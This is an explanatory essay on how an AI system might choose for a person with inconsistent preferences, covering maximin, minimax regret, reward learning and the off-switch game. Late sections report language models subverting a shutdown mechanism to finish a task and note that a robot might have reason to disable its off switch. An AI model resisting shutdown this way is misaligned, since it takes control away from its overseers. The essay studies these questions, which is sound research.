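The lottery is safe only when judged before the draw. If it produces A, the person gets an option that u2 ranks last. A system that judges the final result will find a lowest value of 0 whichever option comes up, so it will prefer D. A system that judges the lottery as a whole uses each candidate's average over the three possible results, so it will prefer the lottery.

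The best argument for judging beforehand is that every candidate prefers the lottery, which was also the argument against falling back on D. But whichever candidate describes the person, she has a one-third chance of getting her least preferred of the three. Maximin protects her if the system follows the wrong candidate, but not from bad luck in the draw.

The system also has to commit to the result of the lottery. If it draws A and then applies maximin again, it will compare A's lowest value of 0 with the lottery's 0.5 and draw again. It will do the same after drawing B or C, so the person will never receive anything.

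### Axioms for caution

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the standard foundation for maximin in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989). They consider someone who doesn't know which of several states of the world is actual and has no single set of probabilities for them. In the AI system's case, the states are the three candidates.

Gilboa and Schmeidler keep completeness, transitivity and continuity. They also require that an option at least as good in every state ranks at least as high, and that the person isn't indifferent between everything. Two further conditions replace the independence condition of expected utility theory:

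- Certainty independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, leaves their ranking unchanged if the third option is equally good in every state.
- Uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

In the example, A and B tie under maximin with a lowest value of 0. D has the same value under every candidate, so mixing each equally with D preserves the tie, at 0.2. But mixing each equally with B breaks the tie. The mixture of A and B has a lowest value of 0.25, while B mixed with itself is still B, with a lowest value of 0. Ordinary independence forbids this. Uncertainty aversion allows it, because A and B do badly under different candidates, so mixing them raises the lowest value.

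Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a preference meets all these conditions exactly when it ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some set W of probability distributions. With candidates in place of states, the formula is:

value of x = min over w in W of Σ w_i × u_i(x)

The axioms don't determine how large W is. If it contains a single distribution, the rule is a weighted sum. If it contains every possible distribution, the rule is maximin, because the least favourable distribution puts all its weight on the least favourable candidate. So accepting the axioms doesn't commit someone to preparing for the very worst case. Requiring the states to be treated symmetrically doesn't either, since a weighted sum with equal weights is also symmetrical. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) derives the pure worst-case rule by adding both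 symmetry and a condition called independence of irrelevant information.

Another argument starts from the unanimity relation and ranks the pairs of options it leaves unranked. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) describes how Gilboa, Schmeidler and two colleagues did this with two preference relations. One contains only the comparisons that a person could defend to anyone. The other is complete, and contains choices that nobody could convince her were wrong. The consistency condition requires the complete relation to keep every comparison in the defensible one. The caution condition requires it to favour a sure option over an uncertain one unless the defensible relation ranks the uncertain option at least as high.

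These conditions imply maximin. Take an option x whose lowest value under any candidate is 0.3. Every candidate ranks x at least as high as a sure option worth 0.29, so by consistency the complete relation does too. At least one candidate ranks x below a sure option worth 0.31, so by caution the complete relation ranks the sure option at least as high as x. The first argument works for any sure value below 0.3 and the second for any above it, so x is exactly as good as a sure 0.3. The same reasoning applies to every option, so each is worth its lowest value under any candidate.

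Caution is the condition most open to criticism. The unanimity relation does not rank A against a sure 0.4, so a bolder person could prefer A. If she always favoured the uncertain option when at least one candidate did, she would rank options by their highest value. Her ranking and the cautious one both respect everything the candidates agree on.

Both arguments also need a sure option. In the original setting one is easy to find, such as a payment of ten euros in every state. When candidates replace states, an option is sure only if every candidate assigns it the same number, and those numbers depend on the scale chosen for each candidate.

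### A planner who does not know which choices to trust

Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, apply this theory to a person whose choices are inconsistent because they vary with the frame, meaning the way a decision is presented. A benevolent planner sets a policy for her. Naik and Reck assume that she has a coherent true preference, that her choices within any one frame are coherent, and that in one of the frames they reveal the true preference. The planner knows what she would choose in each frame but not which frame to trust.

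The frames correspond to candidates, but the planner knows more than a system with the circular record. The planner can learn a whole ordering from choices within a frame, whereas the system has to reconstruct ABC, BCA and CAB from three answers.

Naik and Reck assume that the planner's own ranking of outcomes is complete, transitive and continuous, that it respects unanimity between frames, and that there is some good that the person always wants more of. They show that, under these assumptions, the planner's objective can depend only on the person's utility in each frame and can never fall when one of those utilities rises. The planner still needs a way to trade a gain in one frame against a loss in another, and Naik and Reck offer two.

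A planner who has a single set of weights for the frames and satisfies independence must maximise a weighted sum. The weights may be probabilities that each frame is the right one, or judgements about how much each deserves to count. Such a planner can still be cautious by treating each extra dollar as worth less than the one before, so that disagreement between frames counts against a policy. With equal weights, a policy worth $50 in both frames then beats one worth $100 in one frame and nothing in the other.

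A planner who finds many weightings of the frames plausible, and who satisfies conditions modelled on Gilboa and Schmeidler's, must choose the option whose lowest weighted sum across those weightings is highest. The planner could admit every weighting of the frames that seem relevant, which gives maximin over those frames. Or the planner could start from a best guess and admit all weightings within some distance of it. A distance of zero gives the weighted sum, and a large enough distance gives maximin.

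Naik and Reck then work out what caution recommends in three areas of policy.

People often stay with a default, such as a preset pension contribution, as though leaving it had a fixed cost. That cost may be real or may reflect a bias, and Goldin and Reck (2022) found in *Optimal defaults with normative ambiguity* that the best policy depends on which it is. If the cost is real, the planner should minimise the number of people who opt out. If it is a bias, the planner may do better to push people into choosing for themselves, for instance by setting a default that almost nobody wants.

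Maximin can decide between these policies. If the planner knows which option is best for the person, making it the default is best under any weights. If the planner has only a probability distribution for that option, the choice is between its expected value and the most extreme default available. The extreme default keeps people from drifting into a poor plan, but it makes nearly everyone bear the burden of opting out, if that burden is real. Even when the planner's best guess favours the extreme default, maximin switches to the expected value once doubt about that guess passes a threshold.

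Many people feel a loss relative to some reference point more strongly than an equal gain, and again this may be a real preference or a bias. Naik and Reck imagine a planner who can move the reference point anywhere within the person's budget, which they admit is probably unrealistic. In the simplest version, the best reference point under all weights is the bundle she would choose if she had no aversion to losses. If large losses hurt proportionately less, an extreme reference point can stop her from distorting her choices to avoid a loss, but it leaves her feeling a large loss, so a planner who thinks that feeling may matter will reject it.

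Suppose a planner sets a tax to correct for a suspected bias in a person's choices. Let V(x) be the person's utility from an amount x in the frame where she chooses, minus her utility from it in an alternative frame without the suspected bias. If the planner gives weight ψ to the frame where she chooses, the best marginal tax is (1 − ψ) × V′(x), where V′(x) is the disagreement between the frames about one more unit. Suppose V′(x) is $1 and the plausible values of ψ run from 0.2 to 0.6. A planner guarding against the worst case uses the lowest ψ if V(x) is positive, which gives a tax of 80 cents, and the highest ψ if V(x) is negative, which gives a tax of 40 cents.

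### Rewards that the feedback leaves open

Computer scientists meet the same problem when they try to learn a reward function from someone's behaviour or comparisons. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) translates each piece of feedback into a constraint. For example, if a person prefers one sequence of events to another, her reward for the first must be at least as high. The rewards that satisfy every constraint form the feasible set, and all of them are equally plausible. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from this set and treat it as the true one.

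Lazzati and Metelli instead define a loss L(r, x) for taking decision x when r is the true reward, and choose the decision whose worst loss is smallest:

choose x to minimise: max over r in the feasible set of L(r, x)

When the task is to choose a plan, the loss is the shortfall from the best plan under r, so the rule is minimax regret. The worst loss that remains measures how uninformative the feedback is for the task. If it is too large, no decision can be guaranteed to work well, and the designer must get more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. For the circular record, with the three candidates as the feasible set, the worst remaining loss is 0.6 if only single options are allowed and 0.5 if lotteries are allowed too.

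The idea has a history in imitation learning, where a system copies an expert whose reward is unknown. Lazzati and Metelli point out that many such methods, including Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's 2004 apprenticeship learning, already guard against the worst reward. A system that reproduces the relevant features of the expert's behaviour does about as well as the expert under every reward based on those features, without having to identify the right one.

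Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the narrower task of estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy, or way of behaving, to another. It first estimates from data how often each policy leads to each situation and action. It then finds the largest and smallest preference for the first policy, M and m, that any reward in the feasible set gives. The midpoint, (M + m)/2, is the estimate with the smallest worst-case error, (M − m)/2. Both searches are convex optimisation problems, which standard methods solve efficiently.

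With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of Rob-ReL's answer is at most ε above the smallest achievable worst-case error. For an environment with S situations, A actions and H steps, the number of recorded runs it needs from each policy grows no faster than S × A × H⁵ × log(1/δ) / (ε²ξ²), up to further logarithmic factors. Some reward must satisfy every constraint by a margin of at least ξ.

In a small demonstration, an agent drove along a three-lane road, and the simulated person preferred keeping right to keeping left by 0.39. Six pieces of feedback were consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL chose the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by 1.64. Halving the possible error is useful, but the range includes zero, so the feedback still didn't establish which policy the person preferred.

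The guarantee doesn't cover contradictory feedback. Treated as constraints, the three circular answers require A to be worth at least as much as B, B at least as much as C, and C at least as much as A. Only rewards that value all three equally satisfy these constraints, and none satisfies them by a positive margin. A designer would have to make the feedback consistent first, then use the resulting candidates as the feasible set.

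Even then, separate estimates can mislead. The candidates' values for A minus B are 0.5, −1 and 0.5, so the midpoint is −0.25, which favours B. The same calculation favours C over B and A over C, so the midpoints form a cycle that reverses the person's own answers. Each midpoint could be off by as much as 0.75, so a careful system wouldn't rely on its sign, but a system that used only the midpoints would contradict her on every comparison.

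### Zeros and units

Adding 1 to every value of u1 leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. A is now worth 2 under u1, B 1.5, C 1 and D 1.4. C's lowest value rises from 0 to 0.5, while D's stays at 0.4, so maximin switches from D to C, the option u1 ranks last. After the addition, u1 never gives an option its lowest value, so it no longer affects the choice.

This change doesn't affect minimax regret, because the constant is added to both an option's value and the best value and cancels out. Minimax regret does depend on the units. If we multiply u1 by three, D's regret under u1 rises to 1.8, and the rule chooses A, whose largest regret is 1. Normalisation could fix this, but the rule's choice between two options can also depend on what else is available. If, in the original units, we add an option worth 1.8 under u1 and −1 under the other two, D's largest regret rises to 1.4 and the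 rule switches from D to A, even though it doesn't choose the new option. Adding such an option doesn't change maximin's choice.

Naik and Reck's results also depend on where zero utility is set. In their model of defaults, both frames give the person the same utility when she keeps the default. If she leaves it, her utility is lower in the frame where the cost of leaving is real, so that frame is always the worst case. Adding a constant larger than the cost to every utility in that frame doesn't change her choices in either frame, but it makes the other frame the worst case, and plain maximin then favours the extreme default. The corrective tax also depends on whether V(x) is positive or negative, which an added constant can change.

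Naik and Reck have a reasonable defence of their zero for defaults: someone who keeps the default avoids the burden of leaving it, so the frames don't differ in that case. They are less sure of their zero in other settings. In a model of people who give extra weight to the present, plain maximin selects the preferences of an earlier self, who plans but doesn't yet consume anything, because that self has the lowest utility numbers. Naik and Reck leave open whether this is a real justification or an artefact of the scale, and they don't claim to have solved the problem of comparing frames.

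A system could copy their method by measuring every option relative to D, the default of leaving things as they are. It would subtract each candidate's value for D from that candidate's other values, so adding a constant to u1 would have no effect. Maximin would then choose the option with the largest guaranteed gain over D. This suits a system whose first duty is not to make the person worse off, but it gives the default a special status that nothing in the record supports.

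### Too much caution

Under maximin, a slightly better worst case outweighs almost any benefit under the other candidates. Suppose G is worth 0.39 under u1 and 1 under the other candidates. Between G and D, maximin chooses D because its worst case is better by 0.01. Minimax regret chooses G, because G falls short of D by at most 0.01, while D falls short of G by up to 0.6.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study a severe form of the problem, in which people's preferences change, partly because of what an AI system does. One of the eight objectives they compare allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person might come to have. Maximin imposes the same requirement when gains are measured from the default of doing nothing, because doing nothing guarantees a gain of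 zero.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob strongly objects now, but he would want to see more if he became a conspiracy theorist. Doing nothing is the only policy the rule allows, and that seems right here. However, they note that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure, and the rule would forbid it there too.

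Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, study a more demanding rule, under which people leave the status quo only if the new option's worst case beats the old one's best case. They propose it mainly to explain behaviour, including people's failure to take options that are better in every state. If the AI system followed this rule, it would refuse to swap A⁻, which is A with a small fee, for A itself, even though every candidate ranks A higher. This is because A's lowest value is 0 and A⁻'s highest is 0.95. Maximin, by contrast, never ranks an option below one that every candidate ranks lower.

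A defender of maximin can say that it is no more cautious than its purpose requires. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) characterises a broad class of maximin preferences as the least cautious ones that are still at least as cautious as every preference in a given set. Applied to the candidates, maximin takes an uncertain option over a sure one whenever no candidate prefers the sure one. A less cautious rule would sometimes take the uncertain option even though some candidate prefers the sure one. But the critic's complaint is that one candidate's preference for the sure option shouldn't be enough to reject the uncertain one.

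A more promising reply is to limit the weights. The system could require every candidate to keep some minimum weight, so that it no longer prepares for the possibility that u2 is certainly right. With a minimum of 0.2, A is worth 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 in its worst case, and D still wins with 0.4. With a minimum of 0.3, A is worth 0.45 and beats D. By setting the minimum, the designer can choose any degree of caution between maximin and the equally weighted sum, but has to justify the minimum chosen.

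The system might also consider the best case. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst in the face of uncertainty* (2024) sets out axioms for evaluating an option by both its lowest and its highest expected utility. A's lowest is 0 and its highest is 1, while D's are both 0.4. D no longer wins outright, but the system needs a further reason to choose A.

### Who decides which candidates count

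Under rules based on the worst case, any single candidate on the list can come close to ruling out an option. Suppose we add u4, which assigns 1 to A, 0.5 to B, 0 to C and −1 to D. D now has the lowest worst value and the highest regret, and A, B and C tie again. Rescaling u4 to run from 0 to 1 would raise D's lowest value only to 0, so D would still lose the lead.

u4 ranks A, B and C in the same order as u1 and reverses the same single answer, so we can't dismiss it for fitting the record badly. None of the person's choices involved D, so the record doesn't rule out that she detests it. For the same reason, we could add u5, which values D at 0, A at −1, B at −1.5 and C at −2. D then beats every other option and the even lottery under both rules. Whoever draws up the list can therefore make the system do nothing, or prevent it from doing nothing, without contradicting the record any more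 than u1 does.

In a weighted sum, a candidate with a weight of 0.001 and utilities of this size hardly affects the totals. Maximin ignores weights, so even a far-fetched candidate can determine the result if it is included. The designer therefore needs a threshold for excluding such candidates, and that threshold may matter more than the choice between maximin and minimax regret.

Evidence can help to set it. Naik and Reck discuss studies that use well-informed people as a guide to what others would want if they were unbiased. In research on sugary drinks, these were people who knew the health risks and reported no problems with self-control. Their choices would identify the right frame if these people were unbiased and otherwise had the same tastes as everyone else. But they may overstate their self-control, and people who learn about nutrition may simply like soda less. Naik and Reck conclude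 that every such method rests on a normative judgement that no data can test, and recommend working out how the best policy changes as that judgement varies.

The person has never been asked about D, the option over which u4 and u5 differ from the original candidates. Asking would give more direct evidence about these two.

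## Deferring to the human

The person's answer to one question about D would eliminate either u4 or u5, which no calculation from the record could do. She also knows things about her earlier answers that aren't in the record, such as which she hesitated over and which she would now take back.

Asking her is also justified even if she has nothing more to tell, because the preference is hers. Each candidate contradicts something she said, and a system that chooses one by a voting rule, a common scale or a degree of caution relies on something she never supplied. If she chooses, she is revising her own answers, which she is entitled to do even on a whim.

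### What the system can ask for

The system can ask the person for three different things:

- More evidence: it asks whether she prefers A or D, for instance, then updates its list of candidates and makes the decision itself.
- A candidate: it describes ABC, BCA and CAB, and she picks the one it should follow from then on.
- The decision: it shows her the options each time and does what she says.

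These differ in value even if she never makes a mistake. Suppose that one of u1, u2 and u3 describes her, that each is equally likely to do so, and that she always answers according to the one that does.

| What the system does | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Holds the even lottery without asking | 0.5 |
| Proposes A, and keeps D if she refuses | 0.63 |
| Asks whether she prefers A or D, then chooses from all the options | 0.83 |
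| Lets her name a candidate, or pick from all the options | 1 |

Only u2 ranks D above A. If she refuses A, a system that treats her refusal as evidence can infer that u2 is right and give her B. A system that simply obeys the refusal gives her D. Treating the refusal as evidence gains more than simply obeying it, but she never agreed to B.

If she names a candidate, she answers once and the system can then handle many decisions alone. But to name ABC, she has to withdraw "C over A", and she may not want to. If she decides each case herself, she stays in control, but each one takes her time. And if the system offers her one swap at a time, she will repeat the circle, exchanging A for C, C for B and B for A, like the stamp collector in the money pump.

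### The off-switch game

The best-known analysis of when a machine should defer is a simple game between a robot and a human, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out in *The Off-Switch Game*. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It wants to do what is best for her, but it isn't sure what U is. She knows whether the action is good for her but can't write down her whole utility function. The game has two steps:

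1. The robot acts at once, switches itself off, or announces its plan and waits.
2. If the robot waits, the human either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

Acting at once has an expected value of E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, waiting gives U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. The gain over the better of the other two moves is

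gain from waiting = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot's gain from deferring is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. However confident the robot is that its plan is good, it loses nothing by letting a reliable human stop it.

In the running example, suppose the system proposes A and the "off" outcome is D. Then U is 0.6 under u1, −0.4 under u2 and 0.1 under u3. Acting at once is worth 0.1 on average. Waiting is worth (0.6 + 0 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.23, so the gain is about 0.13. If the system proposes the even lottery instead, U is 0.1 under every candidate, so she would never veto it and the gain from waiting is zero.

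Deferring helps the robot only if the human's decision depends on U and the robot is uncertain about U. If lightning struck the off switch at random, the robot would get a mixture of U and 0, and it would do at least as well by picking the better of the two itself. If the robot knows U exactly and the human sometimes errs, deferring can only make things worse.

### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car can determine what it should do and the toddler can't.

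To study milder errors, they use the noisily rational model of choice, in which the human lets the robot go ahead with probability π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)). Here a larger β means more random decisions, the reverse of its earlier role. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(override)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the chance of going ahead rises with U, so it measures how well the human's decisions track what is good for her. P(override) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile exactly when

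E[π′(U)] > |μ| × P(override) / σ²

The robot has more reason to wait when it is less sure of U, and less reason when the average stakes are high or the human is erratic. If μ and β are both 1, waiting loses about 0.1 when σ is 1 and gains about 0.2 when σ is 2.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumptions about normal distributions and the shape of the errors. They give inconsistent preferences as one cause of human mistakes, which makes their version a closer fit to the person with the circular record. With only two choices, every mistake consists of picking the worse one. They therefore describe the human as someone who maximises her utility with some probability and minimises it otherwise, and they let that probability differ between good and bad plans. In their model, waiting beats acting at once if

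P(bad plan) × average harm × P(she stops it) > P(good plan) × average benefit × P(she stops it)

The left side is the harm she rightly prevents, and the right side is the benefit she wrongly blocks. When the system proposes A in place of D, the plan has a 2/3 chance of being good, with an average benefit of 0.35, and a 1/3 chance of being bad, with a harm of 0.4. If she is equally reliable in both cases, her veto is worth having only if she is right at least about 64% of the time.

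Designers could try to make a system safer by making it very uncertain about everything, so that it always defers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that a robot less sure than its evidence warrants produces less value for the human. The loss grows with the number of possible actions, because such a robot can't tell which plan is worth proposing. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might have reason to disable its off switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

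In all these models, her decision counts only as evidence about U. A system that is sure she is wrong will overrule her, which seems right for the toddler but much less so for an adult choosing her own holiday. Anyone who thinks the decision is hers to make has to add a separate constraint or a penalty for overruling her, since the off-switch game includes neither.

### Options the human cannot compare

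Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a stage in which the human tells the robot some of her preferences. The robot uses them to estimate her utilities, then chooses between a new option, the status quo and letting her decide. A system with a record of someone's preferences is in a similar position. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred. They conclude that designers should avoid models with no measure of their own uncertainty. A standard reward model has no such measure, because it gives each response only one number.

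They then consider a human who can't distinguish two options whose utilities are closer than some threshold. If the robot defers, she names both options, so deferring has two possible values instead of one, each reduced by a small penalty for her indecision. If the robot already knows her utilities, deferring on such options is always worse. If it doesn't, whether it should defer depends on how it compares a pair of values with a single number. A cautious robot defers only if the lower value is at least as good as acting or doing nothing, while a more permissive one needs only the higher value to be that good.

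The human may also have several utility functions at once, as she would if u1, u2 and u3 all described her. One choice is then clearly better than another only if it is better under all of them. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to a human who makes no errors is never worse in this sense, but often it isn't better either. If A and D are incomparable to her, asking which she prefers won't tell the system which to choose.

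Forcing her to answer anyway can do harm. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli and colleagues point out that people who compare AI responses for training usually have to pick one. Someone who finds two responses incomparable may weigh the competing considerations differently each time and so reverse her choice. The system would treat these reversals as mistakes, making the condition for deferring harder to meet, even though the question had no good answer. The circular record could have arisen this way, so a system that goes back to the person should let her say she can't choose.

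### How reliable the answer has to be

Suppose the system asks the person to name a candidate. Asking carries a penalty of c, in the same units as the utilities. She names the right candidate with probability q, and otherwise is equally likely to name either of the others. If u1 is right, following u2 gives her B, worth 0.5, and following u3 gives her C, worth 0. A wrong answer is therefore worth 0.25 on average, and the same holds if u2 or u3 is right.

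expected value of asking = q + 0.25 × (1 − q) − c

The even lottery is worth 0.5, so asking is better only if

q > 1/3 + 4c/3

If c is 0, asking is worthwhile whenever she does better than a random guess. If c is 0.1, q has to exceed about 0.47. If c is 0.5, even a perfect answer isn't worth asking for.

If her accuracy is below one third, her answer is evidence against the candidate she names. Suppose she names u1 but is almost always wrong. The right candidate is then probably u2 or u3, which assign C values of 0.5 and 1, so a system that treats her answer only as evidence will choose C, the option u1 ranks last. A system that lets her decide will choose A. Someone who objects to the first system probably sees asking her as more than a way to gather evidence.

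The formula assumes that one candidate is right before she answers. If none is, q isn't the probability of anything, and if she forms her preference by answering, she can't name the wrong candidate. The formula also assumes that the candidates are equally likely at the start and that their utilities can be compared with the value of her time on a common scale.

### Which questions are worth asking

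Candidates can disagree without giving the system much reason to ask. Suppose D were worth 0.95 under u1, u2 and u3. They would still rank A, B and C in three different orders, but a perfect answer would only raise the expected utility from 0.95 to 1, so no question could be worth more than 0.05. The general limit is

most a question can be worth = average of the candidates' best values − highest average value of any option

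In the original example this is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

A system without probabilities for the candidates can use minimax regret instead. For each possible answer to a question, it works out which candidates would survive and finds the option with the smallest worst-case regret across them. It scores each question by the answer that would leave the most regret, then asks the question with the lowest score. It stops when the remaining regret is acceptable or no longer justifies another question.

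Including u4 and u5, there are five candidates. Before any question is asked, A's largest regret is 1, the smallest among the four single options.

| Question | Largest regret after the less helpful answer |
|---|---|
| A or D? | 0.6 |
| B or D? | 0.6 |
| C or D? | 1 |
| A or B? | 1 |
| B or C? | 1 |
| C or A? | 1 |

If she prefers A to D, u1, u3 and u4 remain, and A falls short of the best option by at most 0.5. If she prefers D, u2 and u5 remain, and D falls short by at most 0.6. Repeating any of the three questions she has already answered does not guarantee an improvement, since u5 could remain and keep the regret at 1.

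The method has several weaknesses. It assumes each answer is correct, and its results depend on the units of u4 and u5, which are larger than those of the other candidates. It assigns no value to a question that would probably settle the matter but might not. It looks only one question ahead, and the order of the questions can affect where the process ends.

### Stating a preference or showing it

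Asking someone to describe what she wants may work less well than asking her to make a few more choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two in an experiment with 267 adults in the United States. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Their bonus could depend on the agent's choices, so they had a reason to write clearly. One agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, received only the participant's 13 choices, and another received only the written instructions. The participants then chose from 13 new pairs, and Ellis and Huang counted how often each agent had predicted those choices correctly.

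| Information given to the agent | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

The differences are small, but two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from difficult pairs, or from pairs designed to reveal patterns like the Allais paradox. Two choices from easy pairs, where one lottery was plainly better, raised accuracy only to 68%. That fits the advice to ask about cases where the candidates disagree, since nearly everyone gives the same answer to an easy question.

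Inconsistent people were harder to predict from either their written instructions or their choices. Ellis and Huang counted how many times, out of four, each participant's first set of choices departed from expected utility as in the Allais paradox. Each departure lowered the accuracy of the agent given written instructions by 4.1 percentage points and that of the agent given choices by 2.6. The two agents did about equally well for people with no departures. One explanation they offer is that inconsistent people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. Inconsistent people may therefore be the worst at explaining their choices, even though their choices most need explaining.

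The participants also had to choose which agent should act for them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% chose that agent, which wasn't significantly more than half. This is discouraging for a system that asks the person to choose a candidate. Still, the agents often differed little, so a wrong choice may not have mattered much. The participants were also choosing between two kinds of information, which gave them less to go on than descriptions of themselves such as "you rank A first and C last" would.

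Ellis and Huang measured success by a person's later choices, but an inconsistent person's later choices may contain the same inconsistencies. Their result shows how well an agent can predict her choices, but not which of them it should respect when they conflict.

### What developers ask of language models

When a person's choices conflict with her written instructions, models differ in how much weight they give each. Ellis and Huang found that in these cases, an agent with both kinds of information followed the written instructions 67% of the time when it ran on Claude and 49% of the time when it ran on GPT-5.4. Neither figure shows what the person would have wanted if the agent had asked.

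OpenAI addresses this situation in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an updated chain of command, which sets out which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them, and a new subsection on how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what someone prefers. A system following this guidance would use the person's record but would not treat it as decisive.

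OpenAI rejects two extremes in passages of its Model Spec that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model that follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs. OpenAI's example is a user who may later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also tells the model to cover several readings of an ambiguous question if it can, and to check when a person might not endorse a request on reflection.

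This comes close to the view that the preference is the person's own. A system that silently adopted ABC because it predicted she would choose it would be doing what the Spec warns against. But the model still has to judge when a question is worth the interruption. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

The Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Models can fail to defer even when explicitly told to. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to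 allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally take priority over a user's.

### When she is inconsistent, busy or out of reach

The most obvious objection to asking is that the person was inconsistent before and may be inconsistent again. In the small study of repeated comparisons, people agreed with themselves only 68% of the time. But if they had stable preferences and made independent errors, about 80% of their answers were right, which is well above the 64% that makes a veto on A worthwhile. If their preferences weren't stable, this calculation doesn't apply.

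Repeating the same question helps little, though. Suppose she names the right candidate half the time. One answer then has a value of 0.625, before subtracting any penalty for asking. A second answer with independent errors raises this only to about 0.656, so asking again isn't worthwhile if the penalty for it exceeds about 0.03. If her confusion persists, she will make the same mistake again, and the second answer will add even less.

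The system is more likely to help if it shows her the circle and asks which of the three answers she would give up, or asks about the reasons behind them, such as the colours in the ornament example. She may see a reason she missed when comparing two options at a time. The system still shouldn't treat her reply as certain, or it will repeat the error of treating a slight lead as proof. It also shouldn't steer her towards the answer it expects.

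Asking also takes her time, and a system that interrupts her over every trivial choice is not much help. The limits on what a question can be worth already account for this. But the designer has to estimate c honestly, and the company that runs the system may lose nothing when it interrupts her. Benavoli and colleagues note that firms that charge for use earn more when people interact with their systems often. They describe a "corporate" strategy in which the system proposes whatever the person is most likely to accept. If it knows her preferences and she makes no errors, it may suggest any option better than her current one instead of the best one, so she needs many rounds to reach the best.

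Some decisions can't wait for the human's answer. Wängberg and colleagues mention stock trading, where a human can't process the data within milliseconds. The system can often ask her beforehand to name a candidate, which is an advantage over having her decide each case. It can also choose a reversible option while she thinks. Suppose D lasts for the first of two equal periods, after which she gives a reliable answer. She gets 0.4 and then 1, an average of 0.7, compared with 0.5 from holding the lottery at once and keeping the result. If the decision is urgent and irreversible and she has left no instructions, the system has to use a rule that doesn't require her answer.

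## Whether one of the candidates is the right one

When the person names ABC, she may be reporting a preference she already had, or she may be forming one as she answers. Some economists hold that she has a true preference that her mistakes hide, so ABC, BCA and CAB are rival hypotheses about it. Naik and Reck rely on this view when they assume that one frame reveals what a person really wants. Other economists, and many psychologists, doubt that she has any such preference. If they are right, selecting a candidate partly makes it her preference, which fits Armstrong's description of his utility function as constructed. Philosophers would call her preference uncertain if one candidate is correct but the system hasn't identified it, and indeterminate if there is no fact about which candidate is correct.

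### What follows for each rule

If she has a true preference, the system can assign a probability to each hypothesis about it. Suppose all six orderings of A, B and C start out equally likely, and each of her three answers has the same independent probability e of being wrong. An ordering that reverses one answer gives the record a probability of e(1 − e)², and one that reverses two gives it e²(1 − e). Once the system has taken the record into account,

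probability of each candidate = (1 − e) / 3

probability of each other ordering = e / 3

If she answers correctly 80% of the time, each candidate has a probability of about 27%, and there is a 20% chance that her true ordering isn't among them. A list of best-fitting orderings therefore leaves out hypotheses that a careful system should keep.

The candidates' equal shares also depend on treating her three answers as equally reliable. If she hesitated over "C over A", that answer is more likely to be the mistake. Suppose this raises ABC to 40% and leaves BCA and CAB at 30% each, ignoring the other orderings. A then has an expected utility of 0.55 and is the best choice.

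If she has no true preference, equal fit can't be read as an equal probability of being right, because no candidate is the right one. Her preference is settled only where all three candidates agree. The even lottery is still better than D, because its one-third chances come from the draw and are the same under every candidate. But the system may also choose A, B or C outright, because for each of them, no alternative is better under all three candidates.

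| Rule | If one candidate is right | If none is right until she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Gives the comparisons that are safe whichever candidate is right | Gives everything that is settled about her preference |
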